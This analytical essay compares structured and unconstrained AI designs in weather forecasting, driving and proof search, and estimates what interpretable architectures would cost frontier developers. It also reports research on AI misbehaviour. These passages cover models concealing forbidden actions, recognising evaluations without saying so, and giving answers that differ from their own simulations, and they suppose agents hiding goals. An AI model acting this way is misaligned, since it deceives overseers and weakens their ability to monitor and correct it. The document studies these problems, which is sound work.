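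An ensemble avoids this problem by giving a probability for each outcome. Wessel and colleagues compared two learned ensembles from Google, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, with the physics-based IFS ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between an event's forecast probability and its outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics ensemble's score by 24% and WeatherGen by 21%. Between 39% and 45% of records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2.

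Wessel and colleagues recovered much of this difference by adjusting the physics forecasts with a simple formula that has six coefficients for each location and forecast length. This improved the Brier score for records by 14%, more than half of WeatherNext 2's gain, and cut the share of records that exceeded every forecast in the ensemble to between 9% and 16%. The corrected system is still readable, so the comparison with raw physics forecasts overstates how much accuracy a forecaster must lose to keep explicit structure. But the corrected system predicted records too often, and the learned ensembles remained better overall.

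The results also depend on the reference data. The two datasets that researchers commonly treat as the true weather contained about 623,000 and 796,000 record-breaking cases for 2022, but only 317,000 were in both. The learned models did clearly better on one dataset, while the physics ensemble sometimes had the better Brier score for records on the other. The learned models again did better, by 7% to 19%, when compared against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The study covers one year and one kind of extreme, so its findings may not hold for storms or floods.

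Some forecasting systems combine the two approaches. NeuralGCM, which Kochkov and colleagues introduced in 2024, calculates large-scale air movements with physical equations and uses a neural network for smaller processes such as cloud formation. Its developers reported that it was competitive with ECMWF's ensemble for forecasts of up to 15 days. But NeuralGCM is hard to compare with the latest systems. Wessel and colleagues could not include it in their main tests because it doesn't forecast temperature near the ground, and its grid is six times as coarse as the one they used.

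### Physics in the training data

The learned systems also depend on physics models for their data. Weather stations, balloons and satellites don't measure the whole atmosphere, so researchers use a physics model to combine their measurements into a complete estimate, called an analysis. A reanalysis such as ECMWF's ERA5 does this for past decades. Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan write in *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* that the vast majority of learned forecasting systems use ERA5 and IFS analyses both as training data and as the starting point for each forecast.

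A change in the physics model can therefore affect the learned one. ECMWF upgraded the IFS in May 2026 with new ocean and sea-ice models, which changed its typical errors. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* describes how ECMWF adapted AIFS using five months of data from the upgraded system. The centre expects more such data to improve AIFS further. Here the structured system supplies data for an unconstrained one, the reverse of what sometimes happens with concept bottlenecks, where an unconstrained teacher trains a structured student.

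The forecasts therefore show that a network can replace the equations for moving the atmosphere forward in time, but not how well it would do if its data had been produced without physics. Wessel and colleagues mention early models that forecast directly from observations, which could test this.

### Objects and road layout in self-driving cars

Early self-driving systems passed information through a chain of separate modules. One identified objects and lanes, another predicted where other road users would go, and a third planned the car's path. Programmers chose what to record about each object, such as a vehicle's type, speed and turn signals. Engineers could inspect these records, but the planner had no access to anything the programmers left out.

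Waymo has moved away from this design. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, told Understanding AI (*Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*) that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. In the terms used earlier, any such list would leave out some information about the right action.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model whose parts exchange learned embeddings (lists of numbers without human-given meanings) instead of a list of objects. Waymo trains all the parts together. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in readable form, which Waymo uses to validate the car's plans, run simulations efficiently and provide feedback during training. The embeddings can also carry information that affects the prediction but isn't in these outputs. An engineer can therefore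 check whether the model detected a cyclist but can't assume that the car's path followed only from the listed objects.

Waymo says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it replaced many specialised modules with a few large ones, so that data rather than "brittle human priors" would determine what is relevant. It kept detailed maps, which the car uses as one more input, and a separate system that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws.

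Tesla chose a more direct design, replacing its older code with a network trained to turn sensor data into driving commands. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that explicit modules had been easier to debug but that human values were very difficult to write into code. Wayve, a British company, also trains a single network for the whole task, although its diagrams include a "safety expert" subsystem. Understanding AI suspects that the companies' systems differ less than their marketing implies.

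Waymo says it tried purely end-to-end systems and found they did not meet its safety standard at its operating scale. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the company benefits commercially if regulators adopt that standard, since its main advantage is years of testing. Waymo hasn't published a comparison that would let outsiders measure how much its structured outputs help.

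Crash records can't isolate the effect of a driving system's architecture. Waymo reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs counts nine Tesla robotaxi crashes of any severity in about 500,000 miles between July and November 2025, with safety monitors on board. The two figures cover different kinds of crashes. Waymo also combines cameras with laser and radar, while Tesla relies on cameras. If Waymo's cars are safer, the extra sensors, maps or years of testing might explain the difference just as well as the architecture does.

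### Replacing only the planner

Simulations allow fairer comparisons. In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) replaced the learned planner in UniAD, a well-known driving model, with 16 hand-written ones. The learned planner uses the internal features of UniAD's perception system, while the hand-written ones use only UniAD's readable outputs, such as detected objects, their predicted movements and the drivable area. The perception system and controller were the same for every planner.

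The test covered 436 scenarios in HUGSIM, a simulator that recreates real streets and adds other cars. HUGSIM scores driving from 0 to 100, with higher scores for completing the route safely and comfortably. UniAD's own planner scored 32.0. The hand-written planners averaged about 33.5, with nine scoring higher than UniAD's and seven scoring lower. The best hand-written planner scored 41.8. It searches for a drivable path around stationary obstacles, then adjusts steering and speed to avoid the predicted positions of moving cars.

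Taking the best of 16 planners overstates the advantage a developer could expect from choosing one in advance. However, Look tuned the planners on other data and did not adjust them for HUGSIM, and a second planner scored almost as well, at 41.0.

An explicit rule for avoiding detected obstacles helped with stationary cars, but better planning can't recover information missing from the interface. UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, compared with 13 for the best hand-written planner, which used such a rule. The hand-written planner did no better against cars that steered at the vehicle, because UniAD's predictions did not anticipate the turn and the planner had no other information. It also left the route more often than UniAD's planner at turns, where the predicted road area often omitted the correct branch.

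A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. It also has its own perception system, so its 3.1-point lead can't be attributed to its planner alone. HUGSIM doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which may favour planners that swerve around obstacles.

Perception can matter far more than whether a driving planner is rule-based or learned. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested eight planners in the CARLA simulator. The table shows driving scores for four of them on whole routes and on individual traffic situations.

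| Planner | Input | Whole routes | Individual situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF++ (learned) | Camera and laser data | 53.6 | 55.9 |
| PDM-Lite (rules) | True state from the simulator | 72.0 | 53.1 |
| CaRL (learned) | True state from the simulator | 74.4 | 42.8 |
| PlanT 2.0 (learned) | True state from the simulator | 75.1 | 53.0 |

On whole routes, the rule-based planner scores 18.4 points higher than TF++, but the two learned planners with similarly perfect information score slightly higher than the rule-based planner. Most of its lead over TF++ therefore seems to come from knowing exactly where everything is. In individual traffic situations, however, TF++ has the highest score, 2.8 points above the rule-based planner, even though it works from sensor data.

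Other tests suggest that a chain of readable steps lowers performance little by itself. *PIE* (2025) lists scores on a common driving benchmark of 83.4 for UniAD, in which each module passes its results to the next, and 84.0 for PARA-Drive, which runs similar modules in parallel. Both used the same image network. Labels for those steps can still be useful. *DriveMamba* (2026) reports that its model planned fairly well when trained on planning alone, but that adding labels for objects and roads helped training and improved results from larger models. As with concept labels for birds, a model can get this benefit without passing its final prediction through the labelled objects.

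### Proofs in code and in ordinary language

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, a user writes the numbers as 2m and 2n, rewrites their sum as 2(m + n), and concludes that it is even. Lean accepts each step only if it follows from definitions, earlier steps or theorems already proved.

Some AI systems search for proofs inside such a language. A network proposes a step, Lean accepts or rejects it, and the system continues from the accepted steps until nothing remains to prove. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof worked this way. In 2024, together with a system for geometry, it solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, a version of Google's Gemini solved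 five of six while reasoning in ordinary language, within the contest's limit of nine hours over two days. The contests and models differed, so the difference in scores doesn't measure how much the formal language reduced performance.

General-purpose models have since solved research problems in the same way. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that one had disproved a long-standing conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The company had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or built it to search through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked the argument.

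OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes a process in which a model first found the arguments, people prepared manuscripts with its help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. Finding the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at OpenAI's prices, not including the people's work. The results show that such proofs can be found without searching in a formal language. But OpenAI did not run a formal search on the same problems with the same budget, so it is unclear how many fewer proofs that search would have found.

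Searching for a proof in ordinary language may be easier because a model can sketch an idea, check whether it looks promising and leave routine details for later. In Lean, the model has to spell those details out, and may first have to define objects that are missing from Lean's libraries. Translating the proof into Lean at the end still requires this work, but only for arguments that seem to succeed.

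### Structure as a route and as a check

Explicit structure can be used to produce an answer, as in a concept bottleneck or a formal proof search, or to check an answer that an unconstrained system has already found. Using it to produce answers limits which ones the system can find. When it is used as a check, the search stays unconstrained, but the system can use only the answers that pass.

Suppose an unconstrained system offers proofs for 80 of 100 problems, and 60 of them are correct. It translates 50 of the correct proofs into Lean, and Lean rejects the other 30 proofs, so the user receives 50 correct proofs and no wrong ones. If a second system searched only in Lean and found 40 proofs, they would be just as reliable. Compared with the 60 correct proofs, checking finished proofs in Lean would lose 10, and requiring the whole search to happen in Lean would lose 20. Better translation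 could recover the 10 without changing how the first system reasons.

The three fields have kept structure in different places.

| Field | What the newer systems do without structure | Where structure remains |
|---|---|---|
| Weather (AIFS) | Move the atmosphere forward in time | Training data, starting conditions and a separate physics forecast |
| Driving (Waymo) | Pass information between modules mainly as embeddings | Objects, road layout, maps and a check on each path |
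| Mathematics (OpenAI) | Search for an argument | A formal version of the finished proof |

Proofs are better suited to checking than driving decisions or forecasts are. A valid proof contains everything needed to establish its conclusion, so it doesn't matter how the model found it. A mathematician can also discard a failed proof and wait for another. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem, since Lean can certify a valid proof of the wrong statement.

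A car has to do something at every moment, so rejecting a path is useful only if a safer one is available. The check also depends on what the car has detected, so a path through an undetected pedestrian could satisfy every rule. Waymo's validation layer is partly a learned system, so its approval is not a guarantee, as Lean's is. Even when an approved path obeys every limit, an engineer may not be able to tell from it why the car chose it.

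Checking weather forecasts against physical laws can rule out those that violate them, but many different forecasts obey these laws, and forecasters have to wait for the weather to learn which was right. Until then, the main evidence for trusting a forecast from a learned model is the model's past record, whereas a physics-based forecast also comes with a chain of equations that a meteorologist can examine.

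## Whether frontier developers could afford and would choose such designs

A company considering explicit causal structure for its next large model would need to know how much extra compute the structure requires and how far the company would fall behind its rivals. It would have to estimate both from experiments on much smaller models.

### Converting a higher loss into money and time

Suppose a structured model's loss is 10% higher than an ordinary model's after the same amount of training. In the sweep by Madsen and colleagues, the loss of ordinary autoregressive models fell in proportion to C^−0.060, where C is training compute. If the structured model's loss falls at the same rate, matching the ordinary model takes about 4.9 times as much compute (1.10^(1/0.060)). A $100 million training run would then cost $490 million. If the developer divides the extra compute evenly between a larger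 model and more text, the model is also about 2.2 times as large, which makes every use of it more expensive.

The developer could instead keep its budget fixed and wait for better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, better algorithms would make up for a factor of 4.9 in ln 4.9 / ln 6 = 0.89 years, or about eleven months. Rivals would benefit from the same algorithms, so the developer would stay about eleven months behind.

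| Structured design | Compute needed to match an ordinary model | Time behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1% higher loss | 1.2 times | 1 month |
| 5% higher loss | 2.3 times | 5 months |
| 10% higher loss | 4.9 times | 11 months |
| ParityTransformer | 8 to 14 times | 14 to 18 months |
| Weight-sparse models | 100 to 1,000 times | 2.6 to 3.9 years |

The last two rows convert the estimates that Mack and colleagues and Gao and colleagues gave for their own small models. A concept layer like the one in Steerling-8B might add far less overhead. Madsen and colleagues calculate that it would add under 1% to the parameters of a frontier model, and 1% more compute equals about two days of algorithmic progress. But nobody has measured the layer's other effects on a large model, and the calculation is for a version that keeps its side channel.

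Even a few months matter in this industry. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says leading US companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. A 10% penalty could therefore erase a leading US company's lead over its Chinese rivals.

A 1% penalty looks more manageable. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and by the same arithmetic a six-week delay is equivalent to a loss penalty of about 1.2%. But the penalty would apply to every model built this way, not just to one training run as Anthropic's delay does.

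### How much the assumptions matter

The conversion depends on how quickly loss falls with compute and on whether it approaches a floor. The table below shows how the 10% penalty converts under other assumptions. The last two rows use a hypothetical ordinary model with a loss of 2.0, half of which no amount of compute can remove. The other half falls with an exponent of −0.12, so the total loss at first falls at the same rate as in the first row.

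| Assumption | Compute needed | Time behind |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent −0.060, no floor | 4.9 times | 11 months |
| Exponent −0.050, no floor | 6.7 times | 13 months |
| Exponent −0.100, no floor | 2.6 times | 6 months |
| Floor of 1.0, structure raises the removable part from 1.0 to 1.2 | 4.6 times | 10 months |
| Structure raises the floor from 1.0 to 1.2 | 6.4 times | 12 months |

The last two rows look similar but diverge as models improve. In the fourth row, the compute factor stays at 4.6. In the fifth, it reaches about 9,500 by the time the ordinary model's loss has fallen to 1.3, and once that loss is below 1.2, the structured model can't match it with any amount of compute. In theory, the loss floor rises when the explicit structure leaves out information that the output depends on. A developer can't tell which case applies from a comparison at one scale.

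The sixfold rate is also uncertain. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute, Ho and colleagues measured how capability rises with compute within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models. The yearly gain was about 4, 5 or 20 times, depending on the generation, so a 10% penalty would mean a delay of 6 to 14 months. They measured capability on benchmarks, so the conversion also assumes that two models with equal loss are equally capable.

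They also assume the same rate at every scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses why this may be wrong. In its invented example, one improvement cuts the compute needed by 10% in a small run but by a factor of four in a large one. A structured design could miss such gains if it isn't compatible with the algorithms that produce them.

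Using OpenAI's published losses, Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of its own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A 10% penalty would raise a loss of 0.76 by 0.076. Making up that difference would have taken about three and a half years at the earlier pace, but would take about six months at the recent one. Both rates include the effect of more compute as well as better algorithms.

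The longer figure probably overstates how far behind a structured model would have been. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite appearing almost three years apart, and that most of the progress between them came from training after pretraining. It also cautions that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

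### Costs that the conversion leaves out

A model's average loss doesn't show which abilities it lacks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that the company's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76. A 10% penalty would have raised that loss to about 0.84, roughly halfway to GPT-4's 0.91. Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance that those abilities would appear at that loss, so a developer couldn't easily predict which abilities it would give up by accepting the penalty.

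A small average increase in loss can also be concentrated in a few tokens. If loss rises by 0.01 nats on average but the whole rise falls on 1% of tokens, loss on those tokens rises by 1 nat on average. The typical probability the model assigns to the correct token there drops by 63%, which could be serious if those tokens include the key steps in proofs.

Labelling is another expense, since Steerling-8B's concept layer needed labels for more than a trillion tokens. A developer would also have to update the list of concepts as new products, laws and scientific ideas appeared. Changing a concept's meaning might require relabelling old text and checking that existing controls still worked.

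Structure could also slow research. Engineers would have to adapt each new algorithm to the structured design and confirm that the concepts still matched their names. If ordinary models became six times as efficient each year and structured ones only five times, the compute a structured model needs relative to an equally capable ordinary one would grow by 20% a year, reaching about 2.5 times its starting level after five years. A design with a small penalty today could therefore become uncompetitive even if its structure never became more restrictive.

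### Savings that could offset the cost

Explicit structure might reduce the time engineers spend finding and fixing faults. Madsen and colleagues describe a process in which an engineer identifies the concepts behind a bad output, retrieves similar passages from the training data, and suppresses the unwanted concept without retraining. The retrieved passages resemble the output but may not have caused it.

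Subtracting a concept for academic and commercial publishing from the model's scores made publishing words less likely, but it also made unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely. Madsen and colleagues fixed this by subtracting the concept only from the scores of words that the concept had made more likely. Developers can also correct ordinary models with instructions, filters or a short period of further training, so the benefit of editing a concept is how much less effort it takes than these methods.

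Customers might pay more for a model they could inspect. Amodei writes that AI goes unused in many high-stakes financial and safety-critical settings because its developers can't fully set limits on its behaviour. If a structured model could be sold for those uses, the revenue might cover its higher training cost. But a bank that needs such limits would gain little from just being able to read the model's concepts. It would need evidence that the model can't reach a forbidden decision by bypassing those concepts, and a concept layer with a residual does not provide that.

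### Safety proposals that depend on good performance

Some researchers propose AI systems meant to be safer than today's leading models, and how widely developers adopt them will depend partly on how well they perform. One is Scientist AI, which is designed to predict the effects of actions without having goals of its own. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) make a mathematical case for it in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They call the predictor disinterested because its training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it.

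The system would first convert its sources into records of who claimed what. If a company states on its website that a bridge is safe, the system would record that the company made this claim on a certain date. The predictor would then treat the claim as evidence and estimate whether the bridge is safe. This is meant to stop it from simply imitating what people say.

For harder questions, a second component proposes intermediate statements for the predictor to evaluate. Suppose it proposes "the bridge has a crack", and the predictor gives that a probability of 0.3. If the bridge has a 0.2 chance of being safe with a crack and a 0.9 chance without one, the overall probability that it is safe is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69. A reader can check the statements and the arithmetic, but a neural network supplies all three input probabilities, so the answer can still depend on information that nobody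 wrote down.

Bengio and colleagues argue that accuracy and safety support each other in this design, because the constraints that make predictions accurate also make coordinated deception difficult. They say competitive performance depends on separate premises about how well a network can approximate the ideal predictions and how reliably the statements keep their meaning, and they don't claim to have shown that the predictor would match the best models. They also specify what the conversion of sources must achieve but don't give a complete algorithm for it.

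The restriction on training may reduce performance more than the requirement for readable statements does. It rules out reinforcement learning that gives the predictor a preference for certain outcomes in the world, and reinforcement learning is one of the main ways developers get useful abilities from a pretrained model. Bengio and colleagues would put any goal-directed behaviour in separate code that people can audit, and the predictor would check proposed actions for harm. Experiments are needed to determine whether that arrangement could do the work of a leading AI agent.

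The 2024 Guaranteed Safe AI proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues keeps its world model and verifier outside the network that suggests actions, so the design would not raise that network's loss. Developers would, however, have to build the world model and write the specification, and the system would reject safe actions that the verifier failed to prove safe, much as Lean rejects correct proofs that a model translates badly.

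If AI agents did much of the modelling and verification, as ARIA intends for its programme, the approach would become cheaper as ordinary models improved. People would still need to confirm that the world model described the right system, which is much less work when modelling an industrial controller than when modelling a company's negotiations with its customers.

### The argument that general methods win

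Built-in structure may not stay competitive as computing power grows. In his widely cited 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that exploit this growth eventually beat methods based on human knowledge. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where building in expert knowledge helped at first but systems that relied on large-scale search or learning later did better.

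Pachocki similarly writes that developers of today's models mostly harness intelligence that comes from "a much simpler and less interpretable process" of training a predictor on a very large body of data. Weather forecasting's move from physical equations to learned models and self-driving cars' move from lists of objects to embeddings also fit Sutton's pattern.

Sutton's critics reply that successful networks contain human knowledge too. The roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out in *A Better Lesson*, also from 2019, that people designed convolutional networks, a standard type of image network, to recognise an object wherever it appears in a picture. This is a fair objection to the idea that designers should build in nothing, but that design restricts what a network can learn far less than a fixed list of concepts does.

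A better defence of explicit structure is that people no longer have to write it. A language model can search through thousands of candidate programs, which combines learning and search, the two general methods that Sutton favoured. But in the ARC-AGI-3 trials, agents that didn't have to write a program also improved, so structured methods can benefit from scale without narrowing the gap with unconstrained ones.

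Sutton's examples also concern only performance. A developer might accept a weaker system whose answers it could verify, as with proofs checked in Lean. Sutton's argument could then be used to predict how much performance the developer would give up, but not to decide whether it should.

### Whether anyone could read a large explicit model

The loss in performance is only justified if people can use the structure, and a model that covers most of the knowledge in a leading AI system might be too large to understand. Reading the descriptions of Steerling-8B's 33,732 named concepts, at one minute each, would take a person about 14 working weeks. If the concepts could also affect one another, as in a causal graph, that person would have about 569 million pairs to consider. Even for much simpler behaviour, the programs that Kasenberg and colleagues found became harder to understand as their accuracy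 approached that of neural networks.

People rarely need to read a whole model at once. Programmers work on software with millions of lines by dividing it into parts, searching it and testing each part separately. Similarly, an engineer investigating one bad output could look only at the concepts that contributed to it. This works if the parts are fairly independent and their names are accurate. An answer with thousands of small contributions would be as hard to follow as one from the original network, even if each contribution had a clear label.

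Ordinary networks may also be easier to interpret than researchers once thought, which would weaken the case for accepting worse performance to get built-in structure. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, quoted in *I Can See Everything* (2026), estimates from preliminary audits that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. The post describes the finding as important but partly overstated, and warns against comparing the 90% directly with an earlier figure of 1.7%. Knowing what most neurons respond to is also much less than knowing how they produce an answer together.

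Tests of whole explanations are less encouraging. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which defends the goal of fully understanding networks, concedes that every existing technique scores exactly zero on the strictest measures available. Researchers use weaker measures to make progress. A developer therefore can't yet assume that it could train an unconstrained model and later obtain the same understanding without giving anything up.

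### What leading developers are doing

The largest developers have so far put their effort into inspecting ordinary models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on breaking networks down into understandable components but now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change, which it described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) as a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly.

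Lindsey's reasons are mostly practical. Anthropic needs to investigate unwanted behaviour in the models it already has, including attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and a new architecture would not help with those models. Its newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written reasoning may reveal less than it used to.

One of Anthropic's tools shows how a developer can add readable structure without changing the model's predictions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which trains one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that description. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activations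 represented it as being under evaluation but its output didn't mention this.

The original model never has to use these descriptions, so the tool doesn't affect its accuracy. For the same reason, a description may leave out something the prediction depends on. Training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activation and doesn't directly reward faithful ones. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative as training continued, and they checked their main findings with other methods.

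OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes judging alignment by behaviour, using fixed tests, observations of models in training and use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. The company acknowledges that models are getting better at recognising artificial tests. Built-in causal structure might provide evidence that doesn't depend on the model mistaking a test for real use, but the post doesn't propose it.

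These choices are consistent with competitive pressure, though they don't prove that performance loss was the reason. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The company has still accepted some delays, and Mathur reports that it now assesses the effects of significant algorithmic advances on safety and monitoring before using them in training. Such a rule could favour a slightly less efficient design that was easier to monitor.

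Shared limits could also make developers more willing to choose structured models. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain loss until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. If every company had to wait at the same limit, one with a structured model could catch up during the wait and might even reach the milestone sooner. Without a shared rule, a company that chose the structured model would be at a disadvantage to any rival that kept the more capable design.

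### Using structure one task at a time

A developer can use different designs for different predictions. It can train an ordinary model and have it write a program when a task needs one. If a hospital asks how many nurses it needs on a winter night, an AI agent could write a simulation of arriving patients, run it with different staffing levels, and report the waiting times. The hospital's managers could then inspect the assumed arrival rate and rerun the simulation with their own figures.

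Having an agent write and run programs for some tasks is much easier to afford than a structured architecture. If all tasks would otherwise cost the same, and using a program makes a task ten times as expensive, then doing so for 2% of tasks raises total running costs by 18%. Training costs and pretraining loss don't change. The agent can still answer directly when a task has no useful short program, such as judging the tone of a letter.

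The saving comes from leaving most of the model's behaviour unstructured. A network still determines whether to write a simulation, which causes to include and how to interpret the results. It could also run the simulation and then give an answer that differs from the output, as the agents in Rodionov's experiments could. To prevent this, a developer can have separate software return the simulation's output directly and label every answer that didn't come from a simulation. Users would then know which answers they could trace, but they would still have to judge whether the simulation left out something important.

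Causal structure built into the architecture would cover cases that the agent doesn't recognise as needing a program, including its choice of what to do next. Those cases matter most to someone worried about hidden goals, because an agent concealing its reasons could write an accurate hospital simulation without revealing them. The simulation may be enough for a manager who only wants a sound staffing plan.
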